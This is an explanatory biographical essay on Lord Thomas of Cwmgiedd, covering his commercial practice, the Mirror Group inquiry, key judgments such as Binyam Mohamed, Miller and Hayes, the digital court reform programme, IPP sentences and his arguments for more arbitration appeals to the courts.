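# Lord Thomas of Cwmgiedd: commercial barrister, Lord Chief Justice and law reformer

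## How did a commercial barrister become head of the judiciary?

John Thomas, Lord Thomas of Cwmgiedd (born 1947), is a Welsh lawyer who was Lord Chief Justice of England and Wales from 2013 to 2017. The Lord Chief Justice heads the judiciary, hears cases and speaks for the judges to government and Parliament. Thomas took the office after more than twenty years as a barrister in business disputes and seventeen as a judge. He has since chaired a commission on justice in Wales, sat in the House of Lords as a crossbencher (a member of no party group) and presided over an international commercial court in Qatar. He ran courts as well as sitting in them, and his career matters chiefly for his efforts to change how they worked.

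### The commercial Bar

Thomas grew up in the Swansea Valley. His father was a solicitor and Under Sheriff of Breconshire, according to Legal Wales, a body for Welsh lawyers. Thomas read law at Trinity Hall, Cambridge, from 1966 to 1969 and took a first every year, as Lord Dyson, then Master of the Rolls (the judge who heads civil justice), recalled in his *Speech at the Swearing-in of the Lord Chief Justice* (2013). Gray's Inn, one of the four societies that admit barristers, called Thomas to the Bar in 1969. After a year at the University of Chicago Law School as a Commonwealth Fellow, he began practice in 1972 at 4 Essex Court, a set of commercial barristers in London now called Essex Court Chambers.

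In England and Wales, solicitors usually deal with the client and prepare the case, while barristers argue it in court and advise on difficult points of law. A commercial barrister does this for businesses. PRIME Finance's *Expert resume of Lord Thomas of Cwmgiedd* lists his fields as banking, shipping and reinsurance. A banking case may be about whether a bank has to honour a guarantee, and a shipping case might be about who pays when a chartered ship waits a fortnight outside a crowded port. Reinsurance is the cover that insurers buy against their own losses, and the parties often dispute whether the reinsurer must pay for a settlement that the first insurer chose to make. The contracts tend to be standard forms that a whole trade uses, so a ruling on one clause can affect thousands of other deals. Many disputes never reach a court because the parties prefer arbitration, in which they choose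 a person or panel to decide in private. Thomas also worked as an arbitrator, and appeared in Singapore and Bermuda.

Every week from 1971 to 1986 he also attended the Islington Legal Advice Centre in north London, where tenants, consumers and people who had lost their jobs came for help. In 1984, aged 36, he became a Queen's Counsel, the rank of senior advocates. He began sitting as a part-time judge the same year, first as an Assistant Recorder and from 1987 as a Recorder, according to the Welsh Government's *Lord Thomas of Cwmgiedd*.

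### The Mirror Group inquiry

The publisher Robert Maxwell bought the Daily Mirror and its sister papers in 1984. In April 1991 he sold 49% of the company, Mirror Group Newspapers, on the stock market. He died at sea that November. The banks called in their loans, the business collapsed, and a huge shortfall emerged in the Mirror pension fund, as Pepper (2025) recounts in *The fall of the Maxwell empire*. On 8 June 1992 the Department of Trade and Industry appointed Thomas and an accountant, Raymond Turner, to investigate.

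Under the *Companies Act 1985*, a company's officers and agents, including its bankers, solicitors and auditors, had to hand over documents to inspectors of this kind, attend for questioning and give reasonable help. The inspectors could examine anyone on oath. If a witness refused to answer, they could certify the refusal to a court, which could punish it as if it were contempt. They could not convict or fine anybody, and their job ended with a report.

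Thomas and Turner interviewed 180 witnesses, and much of what they found resulted from Maxwell's control of the money. According to The CFO's *Maxwell report* (2001), he could sign alone, for any amount, on every company bank account, a power the Mirror's board had granted at a 2.45 a.m. meeting on the day of the takeover. In February 1986 the pension fund bought a building beside the Mirror's offices for £17.1 million and let it to Pergamon, a private Maxwell company, which bought it nine months later for £17.8 million without anyone having obtained an independent valuation. Surveyors valued it at £36 million when Maxwell's side offered it as security for a loan.

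The pensions magazine IPE reported that, by the time of the flotation, the pension funds had £100 million in cash out on loan, and a further £270 million of shares were security for bank borrowing. The inspectors concluded that the company had not been fit for a stock market listing and that its prospectus was "materially inaccurate and misleading".

The inspectors spread the blame widely. Accountancy Age's *£10m Maxwell report slams auditors* (2001) sets out that the auditors, Coopers & Lybrand Deloitte, had known of the practices in the pension funds. Samuel Montagu, the merchant bank that sponsored the flotation, had told Maxwell to set up a separate treasury and bring in outside directors, but then failed to check properly that the changes worked. The bank "had specified the form but had not given attention to the actuality", the inspectors wrote, as quoted in *Maxwell and the Mirror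 Group Newspapers plc* by the law firm CMS. The inspectors' main lesson was that professional standards must come before commercial advantage, though CMS said it was unsure exactly what to do with that lesson.

The report came out on 30 March 2001, nearly nine years after the appointment. The inspectors had been ready to finish in 1995, but the criminal cases came first. Robert Maxwell's sons Kevin and Ian stood trial for fraud from May 1995 and were acquitted in January 1996, and a judge halted a second trial that September. Kevin Maxwell then refused to answer one of the inspectors' questions. According to *Judge orders Maxwell to explain his silence* (Marks, 1998), he told the High Court that he could not afford a lawyer and that his answers might later be used as evidence against him. The Act allowed such use, and a bar on it in most criminal trials took effect only in 2000. The court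 eventually ruled that he had to answer, but under a much altered procedure.

Thomas had meanwhile become a judge, and some peers wondered whether he could give the inquiry enough time. The minister, Lord Sainsbury, blamed the trials and Kevin Maxwell's refusal, according to Hansard (2000), the official record of Parliament. The inquiry's cost reached £8.58 million before tax, including £7.02 million for the accountants' side. Sainsbury told the Lords in a written answer that Thomas had sought no payment since 1996 (Hansard, 2001).

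Despite that effort, the inquiry's direct consequences were slight. Patricia Hewitt, the Trade Secretary, decided on legal advice not to seek the disqualification of any director, and passed the recommendations to the bodies responsible (Hansard, 2002). She also announced work on auditors and non-executive directors, but the American energy company Enron had just collapsed, so it is hard to tell how much of this work the Mirror report prompted. The inquiry's effect on Thomas was clearer, as it first brought him to public attention.

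### Judge and administrator

England and Wales share one system of courts. Magistrates and the county court handle everyday cases, and the Crown Court tries serious crime. The High Court takes the larger civil claims and reviews whether government decisions are lawful. The largest of its three divisions is the King's Bench Division, which was called the Queen's Bench Division until 2022. Appeals go to the Court of Appeal and, in a few important cases, to the Supreme Court, which took over from the judges of the House of Lords in 2009.

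Thomas joined the High Court in 1996. He sat in the Commercial Court, the part of the Queen's Bench Division that tries shipping, insurance and banking disputes, where he judged the sort of case he used to argue. His first administrative post took him back to Wales, as a Presiding Judge of the Wales and Chester Circuit. Each circuit, or region, has Presiding Judges, who look after its judges and make sure the right ones are available for the work. The government's *Peerage for the new Lord Chief Justice of England and Wales* (2013) gives the dates of his term as 1998 to 2001. Midway through it, devolution began, and a new Welsh assembly took over powers from London. Legal Wales credits Thomas with organising the Welsh legal profession's response.

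From April 2002 to July 2003 he was judge in charge of the Commercial Court, running it as well as hearing his own cases. He then joined the Court of Appeal as a Lord Justice of Appeal and in the same year became Senior Presiding Judge, who supervises the Presiding Judges of every circuit and deals with the civil servants who run the courts. The job was larger than usual because the judges had to prepare to govern themselves. Until April 2006 the formal head of the judiciary was the Lord Chancellor, a government minister; the Constitutional Reform Act 2005 then gave that role to the Lord Chief Justice. From 2003 to 2006 Thomas also chaired the executive committee of the Judges' Council, which represents judges of all ranks, according to the ENCJ's *The Right Honourable Lord Justice Thomas*.

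Dyson told a story about those years, admitting it was hearsay. Thomas was working in a hotel and wanted a bath but did not want to stop working, so his secretary sat in the bedroom taking notes while he talked through the half-open door.

The European Network of Councils for the Judiciary (ENCJ), which links the bodies that govern or support judges across Europe, elected Thomas president in May 2008, and he served until December 2010. In 2008 he also became Vice-President of the Queen's Bench Division and Deputy Head of Criminal Justice, so he was helping to lead the criminal courts despite his background in commercial law.

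### The Binyam Mohamed case

His best-known judgments of this period, also outside commercial law, concerned Binyam Mohamed, an Ethiopian who had lived in Britain. Mohamed was detained in Pakistan in April 2002 and spent two years in secret custody. He alleged that the Americans, or people acting for them, tortured him in Pakistan and then moved him to Morocco, where the torture continued. Later, at Bagram air base and Guantánamo Bay, he confessed to terrorism, and he said he had done so because of the ill-treatment. In May 2008, facing charges before an American military commission, he asked the High Court in London to order the Foreign Secretary to release information that would help his defence.

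Thomas and Mr Justice Lloyd Jones heard *R(B Mohamed) v Foreign Secretary* (2008) in the High Court. In their first judgment, in August 2008, they found that Britain's Security Service had facilitated interviews of Mohamed although it knew what the Americans had reported about his treatment. They also held that 42 secret documents were essential to a fair hearing of his case. They relied on a rule from a 1974 decision, *Norwich Pharmacal*, that someone who becomes mixed up in another's wrongdoing, even innocently, may have to give the victim information about it. Before the court made a final order, the American government gave Mohamed's lawyers redacted copies of the documents, which ended that part of the dispute.

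The remaining dispute was over about 25 lines of text. The judges had summarised, in seven short paragraphs, what American officials told the British about Mohamed's treatment in Pakistan, and had left the paragraphs out of the published judgment at the Foreign Secretary's request. They now had to decide whether to restore them. Mohamed no longer needed the paragraphs for his defence, so the usual question of fairness to a party did not arise. In their fourth judgment, *Mohamed, R (on the application of) v Secretary of State* (2009), which Thomas delivered on 4 February, the judges called the issue novel. They had to balance national security against open justice, the rule of law and democratic accountability. They declined to find that the reported treatment was torture, because they had too little material, but accepted that there was an arguable case of torture or of cruel, inhuman or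 degrading treatment. They kept the paragraphs secret because the Bush administration had made it clear that it would reconsider sharing intelligence with Britain if they were published.

But by then Barack Obama had been president for two weeks. In November the journalist David Rose had pointed out to the court that the new administration might take a different view, and the Foreign Secretary's counsel had replied that the assessment of the danger was unchanged. On the day of the judgment Rose asked the Foreign Office how it knew this. A spokesman answered that it had not approached the new administration about the paragraphs.

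The judges reopened the case, which courts very rarely do. Thomas explained why in the fifth judgment, of 16 October 2009, which has the same title, *Mohamed, R (on the application of) v Secretary of State* (2009). He distinguished the general convention that one state does not publish another's intelligence without permission from a specific warning that the Americans would reconsider the whole arrangement. Both governments understood that a court might order disclosure, so a breach of the convention would not ordinarily harm national security. Only the specific warning had persuaded the court in February, and when the Foreign Secretary's side said that nothing had changed, it had been referring to the convention. The Foreign Secretary, David Miliband, now maintained in a fresh certificate that the Obama administration's position was the same as its predecessor's. The judges were not convinced,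 and found an "overwhelming" public interest in publication and a risk to national security that was "not a serious one", as The Independent's *UK defeated over 'torture documents'* reported.

Miliband appealed and lost. On 10 February 2010 the Court of Appeal ordered publication, and its *Redacted Paragraphs* (2010) described deliberate sleep deprivation and a new series of interviews designed by an expert interviewer. The court upheld Thomas's result but not all of his reasoning. The legal blog Head of Legal had criticised the two judges for changing their minds on a mistaken belief that the American position had shifted, and noted that Lord Neuberger, one of the three appeal judges, also thought the position much the same as before. By the time of the appeal decision, an American court had published findings that accepted Mohamed's account, which left little to keep secret and counted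 heavily in the outcome.

### The top office

Ruling against the Foreign Secretary did not visibly harm Thomas's career. In October 2011 he became President of the Queen's Bench Division, the largest division of the High Court, succeeding Sir Anthony May, who had sat on the Mohamed appeal. His cases there included those of the radical cleric Abu Hamza and the WikiLeaks founder Julian Assange, who were both fighting extradition. The Cambridge Faculty of Law (2013) singled out his criminal justice rulings as ones all its teachers knew.

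Lord Judge announced his retirement as Lord Chief Justice, and the search for his successor began in May 2013. The advertisement asked for a "vigorous, modernising, and imaginative individual". According to Counsel, the barristers' magazine, candidates had to complete an 18-page form, write up to 2,000 words on their approach to judicial reform, give a short impromptu presentation and attend a long interview. Lay members outnumbered judges on the panel for the first time. Candidates also had to supply examples of recent significant judgments and name a senior civil servant with whom they had worked. A judge who had only decided cases would have struggled with the form, but Thomas had been dealing with court officials for a decade.

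The other two applicants were Lady Justice Hallett, who was Thomas's deputy in the Queen's Bench Division, and Lord Justice Leveson, who had led the inquiry into press standards, as Baksi (2013) reported in *Sir John Thomas will be next lord chief justice*. Thomas took office on 1 October 2013 and received a life peerage. Dyson counted at least four Welshmen who had held the post or its equivalent before Thomas, including Judge Jeffreys.

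## What did he do as Lord Chief Justice?

### Digital courts

When Thomas took office, much of the court system still ran on paper. Six months later, in the Judiciary of England and Wales' *Response to Court and Tribunal Reform* (2014), he and the Senior President of Tribunals welcomed a government programme to replace the courts' computers, buildings and working methods. (Tribunals decide specialised disputes, such as those over benefits, immigration or employment.) The Treasury committed the money for the programme in November 2015.

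In September 2016, Thomas, the Senior President and Liz Truss, the Lord Chancellor, jointly set out the full plan in the Judiciary of England and Wales' *Transforming Our Justice System* (2016). The government would spend more than £700 million on courts and tribunals and over £270 million more on criminal justice. Every case would start online, and simple ones would be completed there. A person chasing a small debt would fill in a form written for non-lawyers, and trained case officers would handle routine steps instead of judges. Someone who admitted certain minor offences could opt for a fully automated system, which would record the conviction and issue a standard fine. Lawyers and witnesses would join many hearings by phone or video. The courts would then need fewer of their 400 or so buildings, about half of which were in use less than half the time. The plan set deadlines of 2019 for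 the criminal system and 2020 for civil money claims.

On 7 October 2016 Thomas told the Legal Wales conference in Bangor that the court reforms were "the most radical reform for 150 years". The Judicial Office's *The Lord Chief Justice's Report 2016* (2016) dates the last comparable change to 1873, 143 years earlier, when Parliament began merging the old separate courts into one High Court. In the speech, *Legal Wales* (2016), he described the computers as the less radical part. Civil, family and tribunal cases each had their own procedure, and he no longer saw a reason for the differences. He wanted one set of rules for all three, and expected a shared computer system to make this necessary.

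Roger Smith, a former director of the law reform group Justice, criticised the plan. He said he had seldom seen "such a low-quality paper" and feared that ministers cared more about savings than about the service, according to the Legal Action Group's *Justice system reform papers slammed* (2016).

In the Bangor speech, Thomas also predicted that, once better statistics existed, artificial intelligence would probably forecast the results of cases better than "the most learned Queen's Counsel". The legal news site Legal Futures headlined its report *Lord Chief Justice looks ahead to AI predicting case outcomes*. Clients pay senior barristers partly for advice on whether they are likely to win, and he wanted Welsh firms to prepare for a market in which that skill was worth less. After he retired, he took up the separate question of whether AI should decide cases. The need for better statistics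 was a large proviso, as nearly ten years later the Ministry of Justice's *HMCTS Reform Evaluation* (2026) found that poor and inaccessible court data had at first made it hard even to monitor the reform programme.

Thomas was already having trouble with the ministry before he left office. Judges had pressed since 1999 for children to be able to record their evidence before trial, and a pilot in Leeds, Liverpool and Kingston had finally worked. He wanted to try the method next with adult victims of sexual crime, in the same three courts. In March 2017 the ministry instead announced that the method would be used nationwide, and Thomas had to write to every judge to correct this. He told the House of Lords Constitution Committee that the ministry had lost nearly all its experienced staff (*Oral evidence session with the Lord Chief Justice*, 2017). He still thought the wider programme was going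 quite well.

The court reform programme soon fell behind schedule. Its planned length had grown from four years to six before the formal start, and then to seven, according to the National Audit Office's *Transforming courts and tribunals*. By November 2022 HM Courts & Tribunals Service (HMCTS) had finished 24 of 44 projects and the budget had reached £1.3 billion, according to the National Audit Office's *Progress on the courts and tribunals reform programme* (2023). The National Audit Office was most worried about Common Platform, the new case management system for the criminal courts. HMCTS and the Crown Prosecution Service had set out to share a single system, although they had earlier recognised this as the riskiest option. They abandoned the shared design in 2021, and HMCTS wrote off £22.5 million. In about 3,000 cases the software failed to notify other agencies that they had to act,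 and as a result 35 people went without electronic tags they should have been wearing.

The programme closed in March 2025, and that month Nick Goodwin, the chief executive of HMCTS, reported to MPs on what it had delivered. His *Update on the HMCTS Reform Programme* (Goodwin, 2025) put the cost at about £1.23 billion, though this figure was not final. HMCTS had closed 135 buildings and raised more than £200 million by selling them. People could now divorce, apply for probate or appeal against a benefits decision entirely online. Less was achieved in the county court, where 39% of work will stay on paper even after a separate project to digitise housing possession cases. HMCTS digitised only one of the ten smaller tribunals it had planned to. Recurring savings stood at £63 million a year, and Goodwin expected them to reach at least £135 million eventually, compared with a 2023 forecast of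 £220 million.

The Ministry of Justice evaluators found strong support for the view that digital services had met their aims for members of the public, and "moderate" support across all users. Most digital services sped cases up, but paper cases slowed down in several areas. Judges felt they had taken on more administrative work, although the 2016 plan had been to free them from it. The ministry expects to publish its final evaluation in 2027.

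Thomas retired in October 2017, so other people carried out most of the programme. He shares responsibility for its design, where some of the trouble started, because HMCTS answered to the Lord Chief Justice as well as to the Lord Chancellor. The National Audit Office found that HMCTS had not clearly specified at the outset what each project had to do. Consultants who reviewed the programme in 2016 had concluded that the breadth of its ambition was unmatched anywhere in the world. Thomas's annual report presented that conclusion as good news, but it now seems more like a warning.

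### Miller and the "Enemies of the People"

In June 2016 the United Kingdom voted to leave the European Union. Under Article 50 of the EU treaty, a country starts to leave by giving formal notice. The government planned to give this notice under the royal prerogative, old Crown powers that ministers use without asking Parliament, including the power to make and end treaties. Gina Miller, an investment manager, and others went to court to argue that ministers needed an Act of Parliament first.

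Thomas heard the case with Sir Terence Etherton, the Master of the Rolls, and Lord Justice Sales. They gave judgment on 3 November 2016. The UK Human Rights Blog's *Parliament prevails* (2016) noted that they were careful to say they were answering only a question of law.

Their reasoning began with points that nobody disputed. Parliament is sovereign, and ministers cannot use the prerogative to change domestic law or take away rights under it, as Landmark Chambers' *Article 50 Court Ruling* (2016) summarises. Ministers can sign or leave most treaties without changing domestic law, because a treaty does not by itself give anyone rights in a British court. The EU treaties were different because Parliament had passed the European Communities Act 1972, which brought EU law into domestic law and so gave people in Britain rights such as voting in European Parliament elections. Both sides also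 accepted that the government could not withdraw an Article 50 notice once given. Giving notice would therefore inevitably lead to the loss of those rights, and ministers would have changed the law on their own.

The government replied that Parliament could have restricted the treaty power in the 1972 Act but had not. The judges instead presumed that Parliament had not meant to let ministers undo its legislation, because the rule against changing law by prerogative was so basic, and they looked in the Act for words to the contrary. They found nothing in the text to support the ministers' reading, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Royal prerogative cannot be used to give notice of withdrawal from EU* (2016). The referendum did not help the government either, since Parliament had made it advisory.

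One of the agreed points turned out to be wrong in December 2018, when the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a country could take back its notice to leave. The loss of rights was therefore less automatic than everyone in the courtroom had assumed, though it would still follow if ministers did nothing.

The government appealed, and on 24 January 2017 the Supreme Court ruled against it by eight to three (Craig, 2017, *Miller Supreme Court Case Summary*). The majority relied on the same principle, that ministers cannot use the prerogative to change the law of the land unless an Act permits it. Lord Reed, in the main dissent, read the 1972 Act as giving effect to whatever EU obligations the country had at the time, which left ministers free to end them. Parliament then passed a short Act authorising withdrawal, and the government gave notice on 29 March, barely delayed by the litigation.

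The day after the High Court's ruling, the Daily Mail printed photographs of the three judges under the headline "Enemies of the People". The Constitutional Reform Act 2005 requires the Lord Chancellor to uphold the independence of the judges, and many lawyers thought that Truss, who then held the office, had done too little.

Truss defended herself on 1 March 2017, in the House of Lords Constitution Committee's *Oral evidence session with the Lord Chancellor* (2017). She had said publicly that the judges were people of integrity, but she thought it dangerous for a minister to pronounce on which headlines were acceptable, because ministers speak with the government's authority. She thought it was better protection to explain what judges do, and that judges should do more of the explaining themselves. Lord Beith, a member of the committee, accepted that banning a headline would interfere with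 the free press, but asked whether saying it was false would interfere with anything. Truss answered that she had already vouched for the judges and that it would be wrong for a minister to condemn what newspapers wrote.

Thomas appeared before the same committee three weeks later. He had planned to save the subject for a lecture in June, but said he had to speak because of her evidence and a newspaper interview. He called her "completely and absolutely wrong". He objected to abuse but not to criticism, and had recently told a business audience to speak up if the courts got commercial cases wrong. He had never needed to ask the police for advice and protection when he tried al-Qaeda cases, including the plot to blow up airliners, but he had asked for it over Miller. Circuit judges had written to the Lord Chancellor because people representing themselves in court were calling them enemies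 of the people.

His best argument was practical. He could not defend his own judgment in public, and Lord Neuberger, the President of the Supreme Court, could not comment on a case he was about to hear. Anything either man said would also have drawn the judges into the politics of Brexit. If the Lord Chancellor kept quiet, nobody with official responsibility for the judges could answer the accusation. Truss's worry about ministers judging what newspapers print was fair, but she could have rebutted the accusation without proposing any restriction on the press. Public Law for Everyone's *She is constitutionally absolutely wrong* (2017) called Thomas's attack on Truss extraordinary, meaning that senior judges very rarely speak of a minister in such terms, and did not suggest that he had acted improperly.

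### The Tom Hayes appeal

The Supreme Court upheld the decision of Thomas's court in Miller within three months, but took nearly ten years to rule that his court had been wrong in the case of Tom Hayes.

Hayes traded financial contracts tied to Japanese yen interest rates, first at the Swiss bank UBS and then at Citigroup. The contracts paid out according to Libor, a benchmark for the rate at which banks could borrow from one another. Each day a panel of banks estimated what it would cost them to borrow, and the administrators discarded the highest and lowest estimates and averaged the rest. One bank could shift the average slightly by changing its estimate, which could be worth a lot of money to a trader with a large enough position. Hayes asked the staff who submitted the estimates, and brokers who dealt with other banks, to move them in his favour. In August 2015 a jury convicted him of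 conspiracy to defraud, and the judge sentenced him to 14 years in prison.

His defence was that no single correct answer existed. A bank could reasonably put its borrowing cost anywhere within a narrow range, and he said choosing a figure inside the range to suit the bank's trading was normal and not dishonest. The trial judge told the jury that, as a matter of law, a submission was not a genuine answer if trading advantage had influenced it.

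Thomas heard the appeal with Sir Brian Leveson and Lady Justice Gloster in December 2015, two months after he had opened the Financial List, a specialist court list for large banking disputes. They upheld the conviction but cut the sentence to 11 years. They held that a bank had to give its genuine assessment of its borrowing cost, without regard to its trading interests. They also rejected the argument that the jury should have judged honesty by market practice. The test was the standard of ordinary reasonable and honest people, and bankers could not set a laxer standard for themselves.

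Hayes's conviction eventually fell because of the judge's direction about the submissions, not because of the point about market habits, though that point is attractive. In 2022 an American appeal court overturned the convictions of two former Deutsche Bank traders because prosecutors had not proved that the figures were false. The Criminal Cases Review Commission, which investigates possible miscarriages of justice, then sent Hayes's case back to the Court of Appeal. The court rejected his appeal again in 2024, but the Supreme Court agreed to hear the case.

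The Supreme Court quashed Hayes's conviction on 23 July 2025, along with that of Carlo Palombo, a former Barclays trader. Lord Leggatt said the trial judge had turned a question of fact into a question of law. Someone may have a commercial motive for preferring a figure and still honestly believe that it is a fair estimate. The jury should have decided whether Hayes and the submitters believed this, but the judge's direction had in effect decided it for them. The Supreme Court thought there was ample evidence on which a properly directed jury could have convicted Hayes, and it did not declare him innocent. The Serious Fraud Office decided against a retrial. Hayes had already served five and a half years in prison. Lord Leggatt added that the history of the two cases raised concerns about how well the criminal appeal system deals with legal error, a criticism that covers Thomas's court as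 well as the one that sat in 2024.

### Indefinite sentences

Thomas's court also had to deal with imprisonment for public protection (IPP), a sentence that Parliament had already abandoned. It came into use in April 2005 for people who had committed serious violent or sexual offences and whom the judge considered dangerous. The judge set a minimum term as punishment, called the tariff, which was sometimes shorter than two years. After the tariff ended, the prisoner stayed in prison until the Parole Board was satisfied that the public no longer needed protection. Prisoners usually tried to show this by completing courses, but prisons did not have enough places on them. Released prisoners spent at least ten years on licence and could be sent back to prison for breaking its conditions.

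Ministers had expected the IPP sentence to affect about 900 people, but courts imposed it on more than 8,000. Parliament abolished it in 2012 for new cases only, so everyone already serving an IPP sentence continued to serve it.

In *R v Roberts* (2016), a group of these prisoners asked the Court of Appeal to replace their sentences. They had served far longer than their tariffs, under a law that no longer applied to anyone else. Thomas's court refused. It held that an appeal against sentence depends on whether the judge passed a proper sentence under the law at the time, and that later events do not make a proper sentence wrong. Parliament had considered existing prisoners in 2012 and left their sentences in place, so any remedy had to come from Parliament or ministers. The court followed the same principle as in Miller, that the courts give effect to what Parliament has enacted, but here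 the result was to keep people in prison.

After retiring, Thomas could press for the remedy himself. In 2022 the House of Commons Justice Committee recommended that courts resentence everyone serving an IPP, but the government declined. The Howard League for Penal Reform, a charity, then convened a working group under Thomas to look for an alternative that ministers might accept. Its main proposal, published in June 2025, was that the Parole Board should set a release date within the next two years and specify what had to happen first to make the release safe, rather than consider only whether a prisoner was safe to release now. Prisoners and prison and probation staff would then have a date to work towards.

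The Labour government refused this too. Lord Timpson, the prisons minister, would not accept a scheme that could release someone who had not passed the Parole Board's existing safety test. The two sides disagree about who should bear the risk. Under the current test, prisoners stay in prison unless the Board is confident they are safe to release, however minor the original offence and however many years have passed. Thomas's scheme would have the public bear some of that uncertainty, as it does when a prisoner reaches the end of a fixed sentence. Ministers preferred to help prisoners prepare for parole hearings and to rely on the Victims and Prisoners Act 2024, which shortened the licence period for people already released. In mid-2025 about 2,500 people were still in prison on IPP sentences, and roughly 1,000 of them had never been released.

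## How has he tried to keep commercial law up to date?

As Lord Chief Justice, Thomas worried that the courts no longer heard enough business disputes to keep commercial law current. He made the argument on 9 March 2016 in *Developing commercial law through the courts*, the annual lecture of BAILII, a charity that publishes judgments free online. The common law grows because courts publish their reasons and later courts follow them, so a ruling on a standard clause guides everyone who uses it. An arbitrator's award binds only the parties and normally stays confidential. If a whole trade arbitrates its disputes, the courts stop developing its law, and lawyers outside a small circle cannot find out how arbitrators are applying it.

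### The special case

Until 1979, either side in an arbitration could usually make the arbitrator state a "special case", a document that set out the facts and put the legal question to a judge. The parties could not agree to give up this right. The Court of Appeal had held in 1922 that nobody could exclude the courts' power to correct an arbitrator's errors of law, as the appeal judge Lord Justice Gross recounted in *Courts and Arbitration* (2018).

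Thomas's main example was *Schuler v Wickman*. Schuler, a German manufacturer, gave Wickman the sole right to sell its products in Britain from 1963 to 1967. The contract made it a "condition" that Wickman's representatives visit certain firms at least once a week. Schuler accused Wickman of breaking this term and ended the contract. Lawyers often use "condition" for a term so important that any breach entitles the other side to end the contract. On that reading, a single missed visit would have been enough. The arbitrator, Peter Bristow QC, decided that Schuler had no right to end the contract, and stated his award as a special case.

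The dispute went to the House of Lords, which also found for Wickman. Lord Reid said that the more unreasonable the result of a particular reading of a contract, the less likely it is that the parties meant it. If they did mean it, they had to make that abundantly clear. The judges also confirmed that a court cannot interpret a contract by looking at what the parties did after signing it. Anyone drafting a contract could use this guidance for free, but it was expensive for Schuler and Wickman. After a seven-day arbitration, they paid for seven days of argument in the High Court, five in the Court of Appeal and seven in the House of Lords. The final result was the same as the arbitrator's.

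Thomas saw the special case procedure abused in his early years at the Bar. A party that expected to lose could ask for a special case to put off paying, which was worth doing when inflation and interest rates were high. A single event could also produce many cases, as an American embargo on soya bean exports did in 1973. Critics said London was losing arbitrations to places where an award was final.

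Parliament abolished the special case in the Arbitration Act 1979 and replaced it with an appeal on a point of law. A party needed a judge's permission to appeal unless the other side agreed. Parties could opt out of appeals in advance, except in certain kinds of case. The Act did not settle how strict judges should be about permission. The House of Lords addressed that question in 1981 in *The Nema*, a dispute over whether events had brought a ship's charter to an end. Lord Diplock, who had argued for fewer appeals in a lecture three years earlier, laid down guidelines that made permission hard to get. Thomas called them "clear judicial legislation".

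Section 69 of the *Arbitration Act 1996* turned the guidelines into statute and let parties opt out in every kind of case. If the parties have not opted out and do not all agree to an appeal, a judge can allow one only on a question that they put to the arbitrators and that substantially affects a party's rights. It must also be just and proper for a court to intervene, and the arbitrators' answer must be obviously wrong or, if the question is of general public importance, at least open to serious doubt. Thomas objected most to that last requirement. A whole trade may need a ruling on a clause, but if the arbitrators probably got it right, no court can confirm their answer and make it a precedent.

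### Three ways to get more cases

Thomas put the number of special cases before 1979 at 300 a year. Statistics published in 2009 showed about 50 applications a year for permission to appeal. In 2015 there were 58, and judges granted 19 of them. The fall was large, but 300 is a doubtful baseline because the soya bean disputes probably inflated it, and parties brought some of the special cases only to buy time. The journal article *Arbitration and the Development of English Law* challenged his figures. Gross cited a 2018 note for the group Justice, which found it impossible to conclude that arbitration's popularity had reduced claims in the English courts.

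Thomas suggested three remedies. Parliament could relax the test for permission in section 69. Parties could make more use of section 45 of the same Act, which lets a court decide a point of law during an arbitration. This suits disputes over an event that disrupts many contracts at once, such as the closure of the Suez Canal, but hardly anyone uses it. Businesses could also take suitable disputes to court rather than to arbitration.

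He had doubts about easier appeals and about section 45, because either might bring back the delays that had once put people off London. He asked whether reform could avoid this but did not say how. Litigation in place of arbitration would not affect the finality of awards, and he thought the courts could now compete, partly because arbitration's confidentiality was worth less than people supposed. He remembered an insurer explaining at a conference in 1995 how easy it was to get hold of any award in the insurance market. The habit of choosing arbitration would be harder to overcome. As a barrister he had helped to devise an arbitration scheme for reinsurance, and its clause had gradually become standard in the market's contracts. He expected it to stay there for many years.

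### The arbitrators reply

The arbitration world did not like the lecture. William Rowley, who chaired the board of the London Court of International Arbitration (LCIA), replied within a week in *London arbitration under attack*, published by his chambers, Twenty Essex. The LCIA administers arbitrations under its own rules, and parties who adopt those rules give up any right of appeal, a choice that Thomas regretted.

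Lord Saville, a retired Supreme Court judge who had chaired the committee behind the 1996 Act, called easier appeals a "wholly retrograde step" in The Times. According to Irish Legal News, he wrote that people go to arbitration to settle a dispute and asked why they should have to pay for the development of English law. He expected the change to drive international arbitration out of London.

Sir Bernard Eder, a former Commercial Court judge, raised the most awkward point for Thomas, which was that many arbitrations never reach the courts because the parties have opted out of appeals. A looser test for permission would make no difference to them, and it might lead more parties to opt out or to arbitrate in another country. Global Arbitration News' *A zero sum analysis of arbitration and litigation is to the detriment* (2016) summarises his speech. Eder accepted, though, that the loss of appeals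 might have held the law back, and he told Counsel that the secrecy of awards was a problem without an easy solution.

Thomas never really answered the point about opting out. In *Commercial Dispute Resolution* (2017), a lecture to judges in Beijing, he said that most appeals between 2012 and 2015 came from shipping, where parties have traditionally kept the right to appeal because they value the rulings. Easier appeals would therefore have produced more law mainly for shipping, which was already getting some.

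Thomas had a stronger argument about who should pay to develop the law. Companies that arbitrate under English law choose it partly because it is clear, and it is clear because earlier litigants paid for the rulings. Lord Diplock had said much the same in *The Nema*, even as he restricted the appeals that produce such rulings. But it doesn't follow that the next company with an interesting dispute should have to go to court to set a precedent. When Parliament was considering the 1979 changes, the retired judge Lord Devlin joked that the next step would be to ban people from settling cases that raised interesting points of law. The barrister Harris Bor, in *Comments on Lord Chief Justice Thomas' 2016 Bailii Lecture*, sympathised with Thomas but thought that companies care about winning and will not go to court for the good of the common law. The construction lawyer Michael Regan noted that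 arbitration is also a business whose practitioners have good reason to promote it, whereas nobody is paid to promote the courts.

In July 2016 Thomas said he had not meant to attack arbitration, but he still wanted easier appeals. He thought it very undesirable that eminent retired judges were laying down principles in awards that only insiders would read. The following March, in *Keeping Commercial Law Up to Date* (2017), he said he firmly believed he was right and that "time will tell". In Beijing a month later, he was milder and put more weight on respecting the parties' choice.

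### The Arbitration Act 2025

Parliament has not so far adopted his view. The Ministry of Justice asked the Law Commission, the independent body that recommends law reform, to review the 1996 Act. The Commission's *Review of the Arbitration Act 1996* (2023) considered both abolishing section 69 appeals and allowing more of them, and recommended neither. It called the section "a defensible compromise" between making awards final and correcting blatant errors. Most people who responded to the consultation wanted no change, and the rest disagreed about what to change.

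The government introduced a Bill based on the review in November 2023, and Thomas chaired the House of Lords committee that examined it. According to the UK Parliament transcript, the specialists who gave evidence included Toby Landau, who said he had helped Saville draft the 1996 Act. The Bill lapsed when Parliament dissolved for the 2024 election. The new government reintroduced it, and it became the Arbitration Act 2025, most of which came into force that August. Thomas had helped to improve the Act, but it did not include his best-known proposal.

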